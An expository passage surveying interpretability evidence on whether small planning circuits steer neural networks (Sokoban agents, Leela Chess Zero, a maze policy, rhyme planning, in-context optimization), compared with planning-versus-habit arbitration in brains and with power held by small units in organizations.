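This case favours the view that a planner directs the rest of the network. Before the first push, the agent often walks in circles, which helps the planner by giving the plan more time to develop. Feeding a DRC network the first position ten times before it moved gave a similar benefit without the walking, raising the share of levels solved by 4.7 percent.

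But the planner takes up well over half the channels, so it isn't a small part of a mostly heuristic network. The game also heavily rewards planning, which every level calls for. The result shows that training can produce a planner that steers the network, but not that a planner would do so alongside a much larger set of heuristics.

Even here, part of the behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box a few squares, moves another, and returns to the first to save distance, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch. The heuristics that select a plan also sometimes depend on features that seem irrelevant. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change which plan is chosen, even when the best plan is the same. Another 21 channels have no clear meaning.

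The algorithm is also limited on boards much larger than the ten-square-wide ones used in training, because the values fade before a path is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let the network solve some levels 40 squares wide, but a larger multiplier could trap the network in a loop.

DRC networks are recurrent, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that uses an ordinary residual network. This weakens the argument that only recurrent networks will learn to search. A transformer that plays chess provides another test of that argument.

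### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with a tree search that programmers wrote, but the network can also choose a move alone in a single pass. Without the search, the network plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and it was trained to predict which moves the tree search would favour.

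Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela represents the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, before it chooses the first. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. A probe identified the second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy.

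The information also affects which move Leela chooses. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied Leela's activity on one square at a time from the changed position into the original. In layer 10, copying the activity on the square where the second move would land lowered the odds of the right first move by enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Copying the activity on most other squares had much less effect.

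One attention head carries information from the square where the second move lands to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the probability of the right move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 values together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one number would be unlikely if the network simply averaged many shallow contributions.

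Search requires comparing alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play isn't enough to count as search. Jenner and colleagues said they had not tested whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with more than one line worth considering. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made Leela switch to the other, so it seems to represent both. Cruz also found information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak.

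The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The head that carries information backward matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. Other heads take over in some positions, and in others no single head matters much. This looks more like a set of look-ahead circuits for different situations, some of which share parts, than a general-purpose search that accepts any goal.

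### When habits overrule the right move

Leela's look-ahead can find the winning move without determining what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, after each layer, the move Leela would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles among difficult tactical positions, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected by nearly the same rules.

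Look-ahead still seems to work in the forgotten puzzles, so the middle layers probably don't get the answer by luck. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and found the same signs of look-ahead, though some effects were smaller. A probe could still identify the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy. In 97 percent of these puzzles, Leela's estimate of who is winning was also more favorable after the right move than after the move it played.

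The right move was usually part of a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. In almost half the cases, the line Leela gave up led to checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a bias toward safe play in the last layers was responsible. They measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change features such as the safety of the player's king, and found that in the late layers these moves increasingly put safety ahead of attack.

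They then edited the activity in layer 13 so that threats from the opponent had less influence on Leela's choice of moves. With this edit, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random edits helped far less, which is good evidence that the safety preference causes many of the failures. The experiment doesn't show exactly how the last layers implement that preference, and the researchers made these edits in only one network.

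The training objective did not reward quiet play in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training procedure's own tree search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 percent of the search went to the right move. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct the habit of quiet play. The last layer does help in puzzles that Leela already solves, so it isn't simply a defect.

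Of the networks described here, Leela best supports the view that heuristics can outweigh a planner. Its look-ahead circuits find a move, which preferences in its late layers can override. The preference between a winning attack and a safe position is at least partly in those late layers, outside the look-ahead circuits. No one has found a separate objective inside those circuits.

However, look-ahead seems to determine the move in most of the difficult positions that Leela solves. Cautious habits override look-ahead in a minority of positions where the right move looks reckless, because those habits count against sacrifices, even winning ones. Such habits might likewise override a planner with a harmful target in unusual situations, but they would protect people only if they happened to work against that target.

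### A maze network with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network in which the conflict is between two goals. Alex Turner turned to this work to test shard theory in real systems. Other researchers had trained the network to find a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

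Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two goals require different turns. Three distances, including the one from the turning point to the cheese, predicted the network's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps along the path. A procedure that only compared path lengths would ignore this distance, so the network seems more likely to head for the cheese when the cheese is close in a straight line.

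About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's preferred turn in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 percent when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

They also manually set a single number in one of these channels to a high value, out of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This comes close to the retargeting test, since the edit changed the destination as well as the route.

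The control was only partial. The researchers scored how readily the agent followed a path to each possible destination by averaging the probability of the moves on that path. In mazes 13 squares wide, the score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, which suggests that other, unidentified circuits also track it. Destinations far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to reach, so the agent's habit of heading for that corner still affected its moves.

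In this network, a few identifiable channels represent at least one target, but they only record its location. How strongly that location attracts the agent depends on other parts of the network and on the maze's layout. The experiments don't establish that the network compares routes, so these channels could feed a set of heuristics without any planner. The case favours the view that heuristics direct behaviour, and it matches shard theory's prediction that different goals are active in different contexts. It also shows that a small part can steer a network without searching.

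### Rhymes chosen in advance

In a language model, the nearest equivalent to a destination is a word planned in advance. Changing a planned rhyme in Claude's J-space changed the end of the line and a word before it. Lindsey and colleagues had described planned rhymes in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the explanations for Haiku rely on testing for effects and hold only for the prompt tested, whereas the weights of the Sokoban network they studied apply to every level.

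*What's the plan?* (2026) separates rhyme planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a suitable rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, it chooses words in the second line that make the rhyme easier to reach. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and circuits that resemble those in Haiku.

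In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A probe at the line break could read the coming rhyme in all three families, and it worked better in larger models. But patching the activity there substantially affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The other models relied throughout on the rhyme word in the first line, even though they also held information about the coming rhyme at the break.

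This means that a readable rhyme isn't necessarily a plan that the model uses, though it doesn't contradict evidence that the other models prepare for a rhyme in some way. The Sokoban work showed a milder version of the same problem. Edits based on an earlier probe for the agent's movements changed the next move as intended 20.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.2 percent for direct edits to the movement channels.

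In Gemma-3-27B, control over how a line ends passes from the rhyme word to the line break at about layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which recover about 90 percent of the effect at the break. A very small part of the model therefore appears to set the line's ending while the rest supplies the grammar and most of the words, which fits the view that a small part directs a large network.

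As with Claude's rhymes, this isn't evidence that any part of the model compares candidates. The aim of rhyming comes from the first line and from habits the model learned from verse, so only the target has a distinct location. In the other models, even the target has no separate location that controls the ending, and a heuristic that looks back at the rhyme word could be enough. The title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links planning to model size, and the only positive result at the line break came from a model with 27 billion parameters, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

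### Optimization while reading

The last case has an explicit objective and a recognizable optimization procedure, but no plan of action. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each sequence followed its own rule, which the network had to infer from the earlier items. In the simplest sequences, each item was the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix.

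Their hypothesis was that the network fits a small model to the sequence as it reads. If Φ is the matrix in this small model and s₁, s₂ and so on are the items, the network would look for the Φ that makes

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

as small as possible. The sum runs over the neighbouring pairs seen so far. The network's own parameters stay fixed, and Φ exists only implicitly in its activity.

One can follow the calculation by hand if the items are single numbers instead of lists. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4 and the small model begins with Φ = 0. The pairs are 1 followed by 2, and 2 followed by 4. The gradient of L is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so a step of size 0.1 raises Φ to 1, and the predicted next item is 4. The next gradient is −5, which raises Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. A third step raises them to 1.75 and 7. The predictions approach 8, the next item under the doubling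 rule.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of simplified attention can perform one such step. They then trained such a one-layer network and found that it had learned the procedure almost exactly. In a six-layer network, an expression with 16 parameters per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss. The evidence for full transformers is less direct. The transformers' errors fell with longer sequences much as the theory predicted, and measurements with probes showed that the prediction improved from layer to layer.

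The first layer joins neighbouring items into pairs, and the later layers fit whatever pairs they receive. This caused errors when the researchers gave the trained networks a different task, a list of inputs that each came with a correct answer. The first layer correctly paired each input with its answer, but it also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input, which adds n − 1 false pairs for n examples. The later layers fitted these too, which made the predictions worse.

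The objective, squared error, is implicit in the attention weights of many layers, and its content depends on the pairs, so it can't be removed and replaced as a component. For those layers, this favours the view that no separate part does the optimizing. But the pairing is a fixed heuristic that determines which problem the rest of the network solves, as one would expect if heuristics direct a planner.

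The result also provides little evidence about control over actions. These networks optimize a prediction rule for an artificial sequence, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this isn't agentic behaviour. An algorithm that training produces also may not last, since other researchers have found that the ability to learn from context can vanish if training continues long enough.

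## How brains decide between planning and habit

Brains also combine planning with habit, and neuroscientists have measured how much each contributes to a choice. Their experiments address what sets the balance when the two disagree, a question that work on artificial networks mostly leaves open.

### Two ways to value an action

A person leaving work can take the usual route home without thinking, but they need to plan a different route if they have promised to buy toilet paper on the way. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) uses this example to introduce two kinds of control. Model-based control chooses an action by predicting its consequences, while model-free control chooses by a stored value.

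In both cases, Q(s, a) stands for the reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Model-based control calculates it by looking ahead:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′),

where T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and "max" picks the best action available there. The calculation continues until it reaches a situation with a known reward. This is a search through a tree of possible futures, and the tree grows quickly. Ten decisions with three options each give 59,049 possible sequences.

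Model-free control keeps one number for each action, called a cached value, and adjusts it after each experience:

new Q = old Q + α(reward + Q of the next action − old Q),

where α sets how fast the value changes. Suppose a rat presses a lever and then enters a food tray, where it finds a pellet worth 1. If α is 0.5 and all values begin at zero, the first trial raises the value of entering the tray to 0.5 but leaves pressing at zero. The second trial raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. A planner that remembered the sequence would know after one trial that pressing the lever leads to food.

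Cached values are quick to use, but they contain no record of what the reward was. To exploit this, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then make the pellets less desirable by feeding it pellets until it is full or by pairing them with illness. They then test whether the rat still presses the lever, giving no pellets so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that plans should press less, while a rat that relies on cached values should keep pressing as before. This is close to the steering test, because it changes what the planner aims for and leaves the stored habits alone.

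When the food earned by pressing a lever loses its value, rats with moderate training press less, but rats with extensive training keep pressing. Extensive training doesn't have this effect if the rats have learned two actions that bring two different foods. Entering the food tray, the last step before the food, also seems to stay sensitive to the food's value, though the evidence is weaker.

Damage to different parts of the brain can remove either planning or habit. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rats keep planning no matter how much they practise. After damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats behave habitually. Either system can therefore take over when the other is damaged, so removing one may reveal little about which was in control before.

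### Letting the more certain system decide

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed a rule that explains these results. The planning and habit systems each estimate the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is. The brain uses the less uncertain estimate.

Suppose that after the pellets lose their appeal, the planning estimate of a lever press's value is 0.2 and the habit estimate is still 0.9. If the variance, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.02 for planning and 0.01 for habit, the brain uses the habit estimate and the rat will probably press. If the habit variance were 0.03, the brain would use the planning estimate. Daw, Niv and Dayan note that a softer rule could average the two estimates, weighted by their certainty. With weights inversely proportional to variance, planning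 would get a third of the weight in the first case, and the combined value would be about 0.67.

Early in training, planning is less uncertain because one experience can improve its estimates for the whole sequence. Cached values improve more slowly, as the lever example shows. With practice they become reliable, but each step of a search still adds some error, so habit takes over. Learning two actions divides the same experience between them, so cached values stay uncertain for longer. Entering the tray requires less search than pressing the lever, which favours planning at that step.

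Simulations of the theory reproduced all of these patterns, although Daw, Niv and Dayan aimed for a qualitative match rather than a precise fit to the data. Their rule applies to each action separately, so habit can govern one step of a sequence and planning the next, even though both steps lead to the same food.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) measured the balance between planning and habit in 17 adults in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. Participants made a pair of choices on each of 201 trials. The first choice was between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 percent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 percent of the time. Each second screen offered two more options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so people had to keep learning.

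Trials on which a symbol leads to its less likely screen help distinguish planning from habit. Suppose symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, symbol B does the reverse, and the best option on each screen is worth 0.5. Someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins, which raises their estimate for blue to 0.6. For a planner, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The planner should switch to B because it is more likely to lead to blue. Someone acting from habit would favour A again, because choosing A ended in a reward.

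| Previous trial | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same symbol | Same symbol |
| Usual screen, no win | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Unlikely screen, win | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Unlikely screen, no win | Other symbol | Same symbol |

People showed both patterns. Across the group, winning made them more likely to repeat a choice, but the effect also depended on which screen had followed. Daw and colleagues therefore fitted a model that combines the two values of each action:

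Q = w·Q_planning + (1 − w)·Q_habit.

The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Habit therefore had more weight than planning in most participants, but it didn't necessarily determine most of their choices.

Suppose planning has weight w and habit has weight 1 − w, and planning favours one act by 3 while habit favours the other by 1. The combined preference for the first act is 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1, which is positive when w exceeds 0.25. At the median weight of 0.39, the first act leads by 0.56, even though habit has 61 percent of the weight. At a weight of 0.2, the second act leads by 0.2. People's choices are partly random, so the leading act is more likely to be chosen but not certain to be.

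The formula doesn't include the number of neurons or stored habits behind each value, so in this example a small planner with a weight of 0.3 would determine the choice, while a huge one with a weight of 0.2 would not. But the strength of each preference does matter. If habit favoured its act by 9 instead of 1, planning would need a weight above 0.75.

### What sets the weight

Daw and colleagues treated w as constant for each person, so their experiment couldn't show what sets it. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, looked for an arbitrator, a process that sets w from moment to moment. Their model estimates each system's reliability from its recent errors. Planning counts as less reliable when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and habit counts as less reliable when the reward is unexpected. The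 model calculates w from these two reliabilities, with a bias toward habit because planning takes effort.

Brain scans showed signals matching this comparison in two regions near the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. Lee and colleagues suggest that the arbitrator adjusts the habit system when planning should be in control. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) found activity in an overlapping region when people weighed social information against their own experience, so the region may compare sources of information more generally.

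A signal that correlates with the weight between planning and habit may not set that weight, but some interventions support the idea of a separate arbitrator. Stimulating a nearby region on the left side of the brain shifted people's balance between the two, and the direction depended on whether the current excited or inhibited the region. In extensively trained rats, damage to the infralimbic cortex restores planning. Daw, Niv and Dayan list this region as a candidate arbitrator because researchers don't usually count it as part of the habit system. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) reports that damage to the amygdala changed the initial weight between two learning systems in monkeys, although neither system was a planner.

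People also plan less when they are doing something else at the same time, which reliability alone doesn't explain. In one experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, participants had to remember two numbers during some trials of the two-step task, and on those trials planning had almost no influence on their choices. Disrupting part of the right prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses also made people rely more on habit.

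If planning uses limited resources, people should plan mainly when planning brings more reward. The original two-step task is a poor test of this because planning doesn't increase earnings in it. Among 197 participants, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Kool and colleagues designed a new version in which planning does increase earnings, and the correlation among 184 participants was 0.55.

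Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then multiplied the rewards by five on some trials and told participants beforehand. Participants planned more on these trials in the new task, but not in the original one. People therefore seem to consider whether planning will help, not just how high the stakes are.

A model based only on reliability can't explain this result, because multiplying the rewards doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) does account for the reward an animal could have collected through quick habitual actions while it was planning. But calculating whether planning is worthwhile may itself take a lot of planning. To avoid this regress, Kool and colleagues propose that the brain learns a cached value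 for using each system, which would make the decision to plan a habit.

### Habits that plan, and plans that rely on habit

Planning and habit can influence each other, although the weighted formula treats them as separate. For example, habit can set the goal that planning then works toward. A journalist may seek interviews every day because doing so has worked before, but still need a new plan for reaching each person.

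In 2015, Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested whether reward can strengthen a goal itself. In their task, two actions usually led to a blue state and two others to a red one, but any of them could occasionally lead to green. When people chose an action aimed at blue, landed on green and received a reward, they became more likely to choose the other action aimed at blue. The reward gave them no reason to aim for blue again, since every action was equally likely to lead to green. It had apparently strengthened the goal of reaching blue, much as reward strengthens a shard that then makes certain plans more likely to be chosen.

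Habit can also supply the values at the end of a search. In the plan-until-habit scheme, a person looks a few steps ahead and uses cached values for everything beyond. People's choices in a three-step version of the task fitted this scheme, and under time pressure they stopped planning altogether. Changing a cached value could change the plan even if the search stayed the same.

Planning can also train habits. In another experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, people first learned that one action was better than another, then learned in separate trials that this action led to a worse place. When they returned to the first choice, many shifted away from the action they had preferred. A demanding second task during the separate trials weakened the shift, but a second task during the final choice had no effect. This suggests that people had already used planning to update their cached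 values and made the final choice by habit.

In brain scans from the two-step task, a signal in the ventral striatum that researchers had linked to habit learning also reflected planning, and more strongly in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train habits, which can later produce the planned choices without further search. A planner could then influence many choices made while it is inactive, and those choices would count as habit in w.

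### How well the experiments separate planning from habit

The review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which the two-step task may misclassify people. A sophisticated habit can look like planning, because someone could learn the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" and produce the planner's pattern without predicting anything. Planning can also look like habit if a person misunderstands the task. Someone who lands on blue after choosing A may wrongly conclude that A now usually leads there. If they win, they will choose A again because they plan to return to blue, but a person acting out of habit would make the same choice.

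Hubinger raised the same difficulty about trained models, whose behaviour may not reveal whether they search. This difficulty makes the 39 percent figure less certain, although the training, damage and stimulation experiments don't depend on it.

The division into two systems may also be too simple. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues object to equating habit with model-free learning, in part because model-free learning depends on reward. People can also repeat an action whether or not it was rewarded, and participants in the original two-step experiment tended to do so.

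Other methods fall between planning and caching. With a successor representation, a person stores how often each situation follows an action, then multiplies these frequencies by the current rewards. In the two-step example, they would store 70 percent pink and 30 percent blue for symbol A. If blue became more valuable, they could revalue A at once without searching, but if A began to lead mostly to blue, they would have to learn new frequencies. Kuperwajs and colleagues place this method at one end of a range, with step-by-step simulation at the other.

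Researchers have also studied planning in harder tasks, such as a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. A model that combines search with heuristics predicts people's moves in this game well. The heuristics score each position and remove unpromising lines of play from the search. Experts search deeper than novices. But researchers still have no comparable account of how people plan in chess, and Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question whether findings from simple laboratory tasks hold in more natural settings.

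### What carries over to networks

The weighted formula applies to any system that adds up preferences from different sources. In such a system, a small planner can determine a choice with a minority of the weight, which is consistent with the finding that a small workspace in Claude can redirect some of the model's answers. In brains, the balance between planning and habit also varies with practice, stakes, distraction and position in a sequence, so an average over all situations can be as misleading for a person as for the delivery robot.

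The brain studies also suggest looking for whatever sets the weight between planning and habit. Changing an arbitrator could give a planner more control without altering the planner or the habits. But a trained network may not contain an arbitrator, or any single number that corresponds to w.

Planning and habit depend on partly separate brain regions, so damage can remove one and spare the other. These regions are still closely connected, and an artificial network may not separate the two functions even that much. Brains also keep learning throughout life, so practice can turn plans into habits and surprises can bring planning back. A network with fixed parameters can adapt to its input, but it can't store new habits in its weights.

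Another difference is that a person saves time and effort by acting from habit, whereas an ordinary transformer runs all its blocks for every token, whether or not any of them plan. Arbitration that weighs the benefit of planning against the time and effort it takes therefore seems more relevant to how long a model reasons in writing than to what happens within a single forward pass.

For safety, the most important difference concerns goals. In the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan, planning and habit both pursue the same reward, and the arbitrator only has to favour the more accurate estimate. A planner with a harmful goal could still predict the consequences of its actions very accurately, and an arbitrator that judged it by those predictions would give it more control.

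## How small units come to steer large organizations

In that theory, planning and habit pursue the same reward, but people in different parts of an organization often want different things. A dozen employees with aims that nobody else shares can still get their way in an organization of hundreds that runs mostly on routine.

### The mechanics at the tobacco monopoly

The best-known case is the French state tobacco monopoly of the 1950s, which the sociologist Michel Crozier studied and Kuty (1997) retells in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*. The monopoly had 14 factories. Each workshop had 60 to 120 production workers, about four fifths of them women, and around a dozen maintenance workers. Rules from Paris set the output targets, and seniority determined who moved to which machine. Factory directors could not hire or dismiss anyone.

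No rule could set how long a repair would take. Only maintenance workers could repair machines, and they objected if a foreman tried. Production workers received full pay only if they reached 85 percent of the output target, even when a breakdown caused the shortfall. A slow repair therefore cost them money, and the foreman, formally their superior, could do little about it.

The maintenance workers made sure nobody could replace them. They hid the plans of the machines and taught one another the tricks of the trade on the job. They also led the union.

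One incident shows how far their power went. A maintenance worker said that a breakdown was serious and production would have to stop. A new foreman, who had worked in private industry, examined the machine himself, found that the fault was less serious and came from poor maintenance, and demanded that the worker be punished. The engineer in charge of maintenance refused to listen. The director thanked the foreman warmly but advised him to drop the matter, and the foreman soon left. The director later explained that the whole maintenance staff would have gone on strike with the engineer's support, and that head office would probably have abandoned him.

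Crozier concludes in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* that where rules make nearly everything predictable, people who control a remaining source of uncertainty have power over everyone it affects. The fewer such sources remain, the more power these people have. Adding rules can therefore give more power to people whose work the rules can't cover.

By the definition of steering used for networks, the maintenance workers steered the disciplinary case, since it would have ended differently if they had wanted the culprit punished. But the factories kept making cigarettes to targets set in Paris. According to Kuty, Crozier expected the engineers to resist any technical change that might make maintenance routine, because that would weaken their power. The case is good evidence that a small unit can block decisions and protect its position, but weaker evidence that it can change the whole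 organization's direction.

When a corridor is blocked, the delivery robot's planner could be in a similar position to the maintenance workers, except that it would then determine where the robot goes.

### Why some departments have more say

Large firms divide their work among a few departments, which are unlikely to be equally powerful. *Power within organizations* (2012) quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who complained in the late 1960s that a preoccupation with power between individuals had obscured this obvious fact.

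A research team in Alberta tried to explain the differences. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the project grew out of a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, published by Hickson, Hinings and colleagues in 1971, traces a department's power to a combination of three conditions: the department copes with uncertainty that affects others, nobody else can easily do its work, and its work is central to what the other departments do. The tobacco mechanics met all three. If the foremen had been allowed to repair machines, breakdowns would have been just as unpredictable, but the mechanics would have had much less power.

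The team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same simple set of departments. Hickson, judging his own team's work, describes the results as clear. Later support was weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argues that the theory is still open to an older criticism of such models, that they neglect how power works as a process.

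Each condition has a rough counterpart in a network. The backup heads in GPT-2 make the Name Mover Heads easier to replace, and the dense connections of Claude's J-space make its contents central. The theory suggests that a planner will steer most when the heuristics have no good response, no other circuit can do the planning, and many later circuits use its output. Researchers could test this by changing a planner's target with and without its backups. These conditions determine only how much a unit's work matters to others, not how the unit will use its influence.

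### Information and concentrated interests

Control of information can also give a small group power. Full-time officials know more about an organization's affairs than ordinary members do, and they stay while others come and go. Robert Michels, who studied socialist parties before the First World War, argued that democratic movements come under the control of a few leaders, a claim known as the "iron law" of oligarchy. In Crozier's summary, a democratic movement can act only through a bureaucratic organization, but that organization destroys the movement's democratic values.

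Crozier found a related problem at the Paris centre that processed postal cheques, where the people who made decisions lacked information that others held and had no interest in passing on. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, describes this as a general feature of French bureaucracy. Someone who controls what a manager knows can change the manager's decision without having authority over it.

The blocks that process the robot's camera images are in this position because the planner can only compare routes that appear in their output. If the output leaves out a doorway, the planner will not send the robot through it. This fits the view that heuristics can direct a planner by determining its options.

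A small group can also prevail because each member has more at stake. Suppose a regulation costs each of a million customers one euro a year and earns each of ten firms 100,000 euros. The total gain equals the total loss, but no customer has much reason to oppose the regulation, while each firm can afford to hire someone to defend it. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The difference in stakes gives firms a reason to attempt this, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

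This mechanism carries over poorly to networks. A million customers have to find one another and share the cost of a campaign, but training can adjust a million weak heuristics in the same direction at once, without any coordination among them.

### When one vote counts as much as 49

How much a small share matters also depends on the rule that combines the shares. For voting, the Banzhaf power index measures each member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that member, then dividing by the sum of these counts for all members.

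Suppose three blocs have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The winning coalitions are 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three together. In each pair, both blocs are critical, because the coalition would lose if either left. When all three vote together, only the bloc of 50 is critical, since either of the others could leave and the rest would still have at least 51 votes. The bloc of 50 is therefore critical three times and the others once each, so the bloc with 1 vote has the same power as the bloc of 49.

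| Blocs | Votes needed | Power of largest bloc | Power of middle bloc | Power of single vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 51 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 52 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 51 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The single vote is 1 percent of the total in every row, but its power varies. Raising the threshold from 51 to 52 leaves it with no power, and requiring unanimity makes it as powerful as either large bloc. If one vote moves from the middle bloc to the largest, as in the last row, the two smaller blocs lose all their power.

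The index treats every coalition as equally likely, though in real voting they rarely are. It also doesn't measure which outcomes a voter can bring about. With 51 votes needed, the single voter can decide whether a proposal from the bloc of 50 passes against the opposition of the 49, but can't pass anything that the bloc of 50 opposes. A person in that position might influence what the bloc of 50 proposes by demanding a favour in return for the vote. A circuit whose output tips a later block past a threshold can't bargain this way unless something else in the network responds to the circuit's objective.

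A committed minority can also win because the majority has no common aim. Suppose 100 people vote, ten of them always vote yes, and the other 90 each decide by tossing a coin. The 90 votes mostly cancel out, and yes gets a majority about 83 percent of the time. If each of the 90 instead has a 60 percent chance of voting no, yes wins only about 17 percent of the time. Contributions to a residual stream cancel or add up in the same way.

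When people copy one another, a slightly larger minority can have a much larger effect. Suppose ten people in an office of 100 insist on using a new form. Another 20 will switch once ten people use it, 30 more once 30 do, and the remaining 40 once 60 do, so the whole office ends up using the new form. If only nine people insist, nobody else switches. An experimenter who tested a minority of nine and found no effect could easily conclude, mistakenly, that small minorities don't matter.

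### Units that lose

Organizations have ways to contain a powerful unit. Crozier discusses Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency that gave outside interests and its own experts a share in policymaking. Selznick called this co-optation. It gives opponents some influence but also ties them to the organization's decisions. The agency also encouraged loyalty by spreading an ideology among its staff. Co-optation absorbs the opponents if their aims change, but if the agency's aims change instead, the opponents have captured it.

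Managers can also take power back. Colmellere describes a workshop where managers used the repair of a device to restore their authority, which put the repair itself at risk. Bourrier compared two nuclear plants that had different strategies for organizing maintenance and dealing with its uncertainty. Uncertain work can therefore lead to different arrangements of power, depending on who else can do the work, what the written procedures require, and how managers check the results.

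According to Kuty, even the tobacco mechanics regarded their position as precarious, because it had no basis in the official rules. Crozier argues that bureaucracies resist change for long periods and then change in short crises, when decisions from the top often remove privileges that have developed around the rules. During a crisis, people may depend on the personal decisions of one strategically placed individual, and measuring power only in quiet years would miss this dependence.

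A small unit can fail to steer even when it is officially in charge, as the factory directors often did. They had authority and prestige, but production and sales were routine, and the engineers were responsible for maintenance. Kuty quotes Crozier's description of a director as the prisoner of a system that runs by itself. Directors who got the chance to modernize or reorganize a factory were much more satisfied with their role. So a director could have little influence in ordinary years and a good deal during a reorganization, just as a planner might steer only in unfamiliar situations.

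These cases don't show how often small units prevail, because researchers are more likely to write about a dozen mechanics who dominate a factory than about a dozen who follow orders. In his introduction, Crozier says his findings are directly valid only for the organizations he studied.

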